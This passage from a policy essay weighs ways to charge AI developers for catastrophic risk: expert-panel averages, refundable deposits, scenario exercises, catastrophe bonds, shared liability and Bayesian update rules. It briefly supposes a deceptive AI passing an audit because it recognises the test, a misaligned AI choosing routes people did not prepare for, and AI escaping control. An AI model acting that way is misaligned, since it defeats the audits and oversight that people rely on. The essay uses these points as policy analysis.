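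Suppose each member of the nine-expert panel would accept any figure from a tenth of their own estimate to ten times it, up to 100%. Five of the nine would then accept the median of 0.5%, four would accept the mean of 9.7%, and two would accept the highest estimate of 60%. No figure would be acceptable to more than five. Even very tolerant experts could therefore fail to agree, and a government that asked them which figures they would accept would learn that before it claimed a consensus. It should not let their answers set the charge automatically, because an expert who wanted a high charge could reject every low figure.

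The survey also raises the question of whose views should count. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues later included philosophers in a similar survey because discounting involves justice between generations. Philosophers have no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to escape control, but they could help decide how cautious a charge should be.

### Does public concern count?

The public is worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Among US adults, 64% think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

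The 73% measures how many people are concerned, not how likely they think a disaster is. One person may be very concerned because they consider even a 1% risk intolerable, and another because they think a disaster is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of doom at 15% and considered that optimistic. Concern and high estimates do not always go together. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the public's median estimate for the smaller AI disaster was well below the experts'.

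Asking the public for probabilities would not solve this, because people's answers can change enormously with the format. Public concern is better evidence about matters of value, such as whether to have a charge and how large a margin for caution to add.

### How the four figures compare

| Charging figure | Reasons | Fair panel | Stability | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Good for both sides | Needs a large panel | Fair | Good |
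| Median | Weak for people at risk | Good | Usually good | Fair |
| Upper bound | Weak for payers | Poor if it is the highest estimate | Poor | Fair if the law asks for caution |
| Ambiguity-averse | Fair if the margin is public | Needs a large panel | Fair if the law fixes the margin | Fair if the law fixes the margin |

The mean is the easiest figure to justify to both developers and the people at risk, because developers pay only for expected harm and every estimate counts. People at risk could object that the median ignores how high the worried experts' estimates go. Developers could object that the choice of percentile for an upper bound is arbitrary. They could object similarly to the margin in an ambiguity-averse figure, though the government can at least publish that margin separately.

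The mean depends more than the median on which experts the government picks. Suppose 10% of all qualified experts put a developer's risk at 60%, the rest put it at 0.1%, and the government picks nine of them at random. There is a 39% chance that the panel includes nobody from the worried group, which gives a mean of 0.1%, and a 39% chance that it includes exactly one, which gives 6.8%. With two or more, the mean is at least 13.4%. A new panel could therefore raise the charge more than a hundredfold from one year to the next by luck alone. With 100 experts, the mean would usually fall between about 2.5% and 10%. The median would almost always be 0.1% with either panel size, which makes it much more stable, but it would ignore the worried group.

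The government should also expect a legal fight over the panel's membership. If the panel counts as an advisory committee, US law requires it to be fairly balanced. A disputed panel can become useless to the government that appointed it. EPA said in its 2026 repeal that it would not rely on a report by a Department of Energy working group, because of concerns commenters had raised.

Courts have been fairly lenient toward averages. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit upheld an efficiency standard for commercial refrigerators that relied on one such average, the social cost of carbon. States that sued over the 2021 values lost because they could not show that the values themselves had harmed them. A developer billed $9.7 billion could easily show harm, so judges would probably examine an AI charge much more closely than they did the carbon value.

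That makes it risky to leave the choice of figure to an agency, especially if the figure includes a margin for caution whose size no evidence can settle. Congress does not have to write the exact charge into law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on telephone companies that a regulator adjusts every quarter, because Congress had given the regulator enough guidance. Congress would give an agency more specific guidance by requiring it to base the charge on the mean estimate of a large panel, plus a stated margin, than by requiring only a "reasonable" estimate of the risk.

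## Can the charge depend less on the disputed estimate?

Even if a law bases the charge on the mean estimate, one expert can move that mean by billions of dollars. A government could try to avoid this by changing the kind of payment. It could require a refundable deposit, charge for disasters somebody has described in detail, take its price from investors or rival developers, or publish a rule that adjusts the charge as evidence arrives. Each of these designs still needs somebody's estimate, though not always of the same thing.

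### A refundable deposit

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed a deposit, called an assurance bond, for firms that might damage the environment in ways nobody can yet predict. The firm would pay a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest potential damage into an interest-bearing account. It would get the money back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not happened and would not happen. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensation. The firm would also pay ordinary charges for damage already known.

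For a $100 billion loss, that rule would require a $100 billion deposit. Suppose the government accepts $20 billion because the developer cannot raise more. If the developer's capital costs 10% a year and the deposit earns 4%, holding the deposit costs the developer $1.2 billion a year, about an eighth of the $9.7 billion charge based on the nine-expert panel's mean. If it took eight years to prove the system safe, the total cost would reach $9.6 billion, almost as much as that single charge.

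The government can collect the deposit without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but the developer still uses its own estimate to decide how careful to be. A developer that accepts the panel's mean expects to lose $1.9 billion of the deposit, while one that agrees with the expert who said 0.001% expects to lose $200,000. The deposit eases the judgment-proof problem by keeping $20 billion available to pay victims, but it does not correct a developer's excessive optimism.

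A deposit smaller than the harm also weakens the incentive to take precautions. A developer charged on the mean would save $4.9 billion by adopting the $2 billion safety measure that halves the risk. With a $20 billion deposit at stake instead, a developer that accepted the mean would cut its expected loss by only about $1 billion, so it would reject the measure unless adopting it also got the deposit back sooner. A $100 billion deposit would restore the incentive but cost $6 billion a year to hold.

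The deposit gives developers more reason to fund research. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, proposes that the authority adjust the deposit as knowledge changes, so a firm could save money by paying for studies that show the danger is smaller than feared. If research brings the refund forward, the developer in the example gains $1.2 billion for each year saved.

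Someone still has to decide how large the deposit should be. Perrings would have it cover the worst believable loss rather than the worst conceivable one, judging believability by how much the loss would surprise people. Perrings noted that the Chernobyl accident made a meltdown at similar plants far easier to believe in, though it may not have changed the probability of one. A deposit set this way could jump after a vivid accident, even if engineers learned little from it. Sceptical and worried AI experts would also disagree about whether an AI takeover is believable, much as they disagree about its probability.

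Costanza and Cornwell (1992) valued the deposit because it shifts the burden of proof to the polluter, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would do the opposite for AI. But nobody can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, especially once copies of it are in circulation. Such guarantees have had problems even in simpler cases. UC Davis School of Law (2023) notes that US regulators usually require them for newly built wetlands for only five to ten years, too short a time to tell whether the wetlands work, and that guarantees for cleaning up mines often fall short of the cost. Boyd's review of such US rules still found that they significantly improved deterrence and the recovery of costs, but cleaning up a mine, unlike proving a model safe, is a job that somebody can finish and inspect.

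A government could avoid the need for proof by using the deposit as security for a charge that it settles later. The developer would deposit $20 billion, and the panel would estimate the risk again after two years. If the new mean were 2%, the government would keep $2 billion and refund the rest, and if it were 20%, the government would keep the full deposit. As long as the new mean could not exceed 20%, the average charge would still be $9.7 billion, but a developer that could show its system was safe would pay much less. The charge would still depend on the panel's mean estimate, but the panel would have better information when it made that estimate.

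### Disasters that somebody has described

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an exercise for AI similar to one the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

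In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. The insurers did not estimate how likely the attack was, so an AI version of the scenario would provide a figure for the harm in the charging formula but not for the probability. If the nine experts gave their usual probabilities for an AI disaster of that size, the charge would still vary 130-fold, from $1.1 billion under the geometric mean of odds to $144 billion under the highest estimate.

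*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the missing probability. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The agency combines their estimates with what it knows from real events, publishes the result and starts on another story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the subway shuts down.

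This method removes much of the confusion over what people are estimating, because every underwriter reads the same story. Separating the story from the estimate also lets underwriters give a gripping story a low probability. A story with explicit steps shows where someone could stop the disaster. If a developer could detect requests for help with nerve agents and alert the authorities, the underwriters could lower their estimate and the government could lower the charge.

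*Dark Speculation* also gives a formula for what an analyst misses by not running the exercise:

missing yearly loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the disaster happens per year, ξ is its average cost, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. For a $240 billion disaster that happens once in a thousand years, with π at 25%, the analyst misses $180 million a year on average. But the formula takes the underwriters' frequency as correct, and the model assumes that their errors about cost average out to zero. If the underwriters overstated the frequency tenfold, they would put the yearly loss at $2.4 billion instead of $240 million. That error of $2.16 billion is twelve times the $180 million the analyst missed.

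Using the results to set a charge would raise further problems. A story that names a date and a street corner will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, so underwriters have to treat it as an example of a wider class of attacks, and the probability they estimate depends on how broadly they define that class. Each new kind of disaster also adds to the total, so the charge would tend to rise with the number of stories even if AI had become no more dangerous. A government could start with an allowance for disasters that nobody has imagined and shrink it as the list grew, but underwriters cannot price that allowance.

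Another difficulty is that a developer could not examine everything behind its bill if some stories were kept private. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues say some should be, because a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose ones they had not imagined.

The method suits contained disasters best. Carpenter and colleagues accept that one AI disaster might trigger others around the world, and that an exercise on that scale might differ greatly from the terrorism programme. They reply that people considered terrorism insurance hopeless in autumn 2001, yet it is now a thriving industry. That is encouraging, but the industry grew with a government promise to pay most of the losses above a threshold, so its growth does not show that insurers can price the largest attacks on their own.

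### Prices from investors and rival developers

Someone who will lose money by guessing wrong has a reason to estimate carefully. AI Frontiers gives the example of US car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. But car insurers also have a long record of claims, which a strong incentive cannot replace.

Catastrophe bonds would give investors such an incentive. The developer sets up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes to cover the losses. AI Frontiers estimates the coupon, as a share of the money invested, with a formula equivalent to:

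coupon = expected yearly loss × (1 + risk multiple)

The coupon covers the expected loss plus an extra return for bearing the risk, and the risk multiple is that extra return divided by the expected loss. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, the coupon is 10% to 14%. The 2% is AI Frontiers' assumption, not a market price. A government would have to work backwards from the coupon to the expected loss, and the result would depend on the multiple. If investors demanded a 12% coupon, the expected loss would be 4% with a multiple of two but only 1.7% with a multiple of six.

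The multiple is hard to know because it includes the extra that insurers and investors charge for ambiguity and compensation for bad timing, since a disaster that triggered the bond would probably also bring down AI companies' shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers know much more about the risk than investors do, so somebody has to make a costly assessment before the bonds can sell. Investors might well rely on the same experts as the government. AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers would suggest a higher risk than developers had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors didn't know how to judge the risk.

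The market would also be small at first. AI Frontiers expects that five developers, each paying about $10 million a year, would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the same prices, $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year for an expected loss of $2 billion.

A price for smaller disasters would still put a limit on the probability of larger ones. Suppose investors put the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion at 2%. The chance of a loss above $100 billion cannot then exceed 2%, so a panel member who said 60% would have to explain why the investors were wrong. Below that limit, the estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly the chance falls as the loss grows. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a tenth as likely, the chance is 0.02%. If each makes it about a third as likely, the chance is 0.2%, and the charge is ten times as high.

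Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would pay the rest, in shares that reflected how risky each was. This would give developers a reason to watch one another. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in advance. The government would need only the developers' relative riskiness, which Friedman would approximate from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Under a formula limited to those inputs, a developer with better safeguards would not pay less, which is also the flaw in the fee for nuclear plants.

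The effect on safety depends on how much the other developers can pay. Suppose seven developers have $50 billion each, and one of them has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Victims could recover up to $350 billion instead of $50 billion. A $2 billion measure that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would save the seven developers only $1.75 billion in expected payments, so they would reject it even if they shared its cost. The savings also depend on the developers' own beliefs about the risk and on whether courts would hold the developer that caused the damage liable at all. Sharing liability could also make a developer more careless. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others would pay nothing until the developer at fault had run out of money.

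A mutual insurer would turn this shared exposure into regular premiums. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. Members understand the technology and would pay for one another's disasters, so they would have good reason to challenge a rival's claim to be safe. But they would all save money now if the mutual collected less in total. Its premiums would therefore be better evidence of the developers' relative risk than of their combined risk.

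None of these arrangements can price a disaster that destroys the market. Suppose a bond paid out only if humanity went extinct. Investors would lose their money only when they could no longer spend it, so they would demand no extra return for that risk, whether they put its probability at 0.001% or 60%. A developer would have no reason to buy cover that nobody could claim. Rival developers and the members of a mutual would have no financial reason to set money aside for an extinction, because they could not pay after one.

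A lesser disaster could also leave the market unable to pay. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out that a crash in AI investment would hurt even insurers that had sold no AI cover, because their own investments would fall. The researchers propose leaving the largest losses to the government, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If a government charged AI developers for that last layer, it would again need to estimate the probability of the disasters that experts disagree about most.

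### A published rule for changing the charge

A government could also accept that its first figure will be poor and publish a rule for improving it. AI Frontiers suggests something similar for catastrophe bonds, whose coupons would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety. At the size AI Frontiers expects, the bonds would give developers little financial reward for improving safety. On $100 million of cover, lowering the coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year, which would not pay for a $2 billion safety measure.

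Applied to the whole charge, a rule could matter much more. The simplest version uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose the government announces a ratio of 4 for a serious incident and 0.5 for a clean outside audit. The table gives the charge for a $100 billion loss.

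| Evidence | Starting from the mean | Starting from the median |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $9.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| One serious incident | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| One clean audit | $5.1 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Five clean audits | $335 million | $16 million |

After five clean audits, the gap between the two charges has fallen from $9.2 billion to about $320 million. The larger charge is still 21 times the smaller, because each piece of evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor. Clean audits therefore reduce the amount of money that depends on the starting estimate, but they don't show which estimate was right.

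The rule also replaces one disputed number with several. There is no record of catastrophes from which to measure the likelihood ratios, and experts may disagree even about whether passing an audit suggests lower or higher risk, since a deceptive system might pass because it recognised the test. The government could leave out any test that experts disagreed about in this way. It could set the ratios for the remaining tests before anyone knew which developers would benefit, and developers would know in advance how much a clean audit would reduce their charge.

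This advantage disappears if the government renegotiates the rule when it becomes expensive. After a serious incident, a developer that owed $30 billion instead of $9.7 billion would lobby for relief, and a government that feared losing a major company might agree. If the government honoured every reduction and waived every increase, developers would on average pay less than the expected harm, just as if they had hidden the bad results. Developers would have reason to expect such a retreat, because the official value of carbon collapsed after a change of administration.

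Putting the rule in law would make it harder to change, and limiting how much the charge could change in one year would make each increase less likely to provoke a rescue. A deposit would also help, because if the government already held $20 billion of the developer's money, it could collect almost all of the increase after the incident without sending a bill. To waive the increase, the legislature would have to vote to return the money to a company whose system had just failed.
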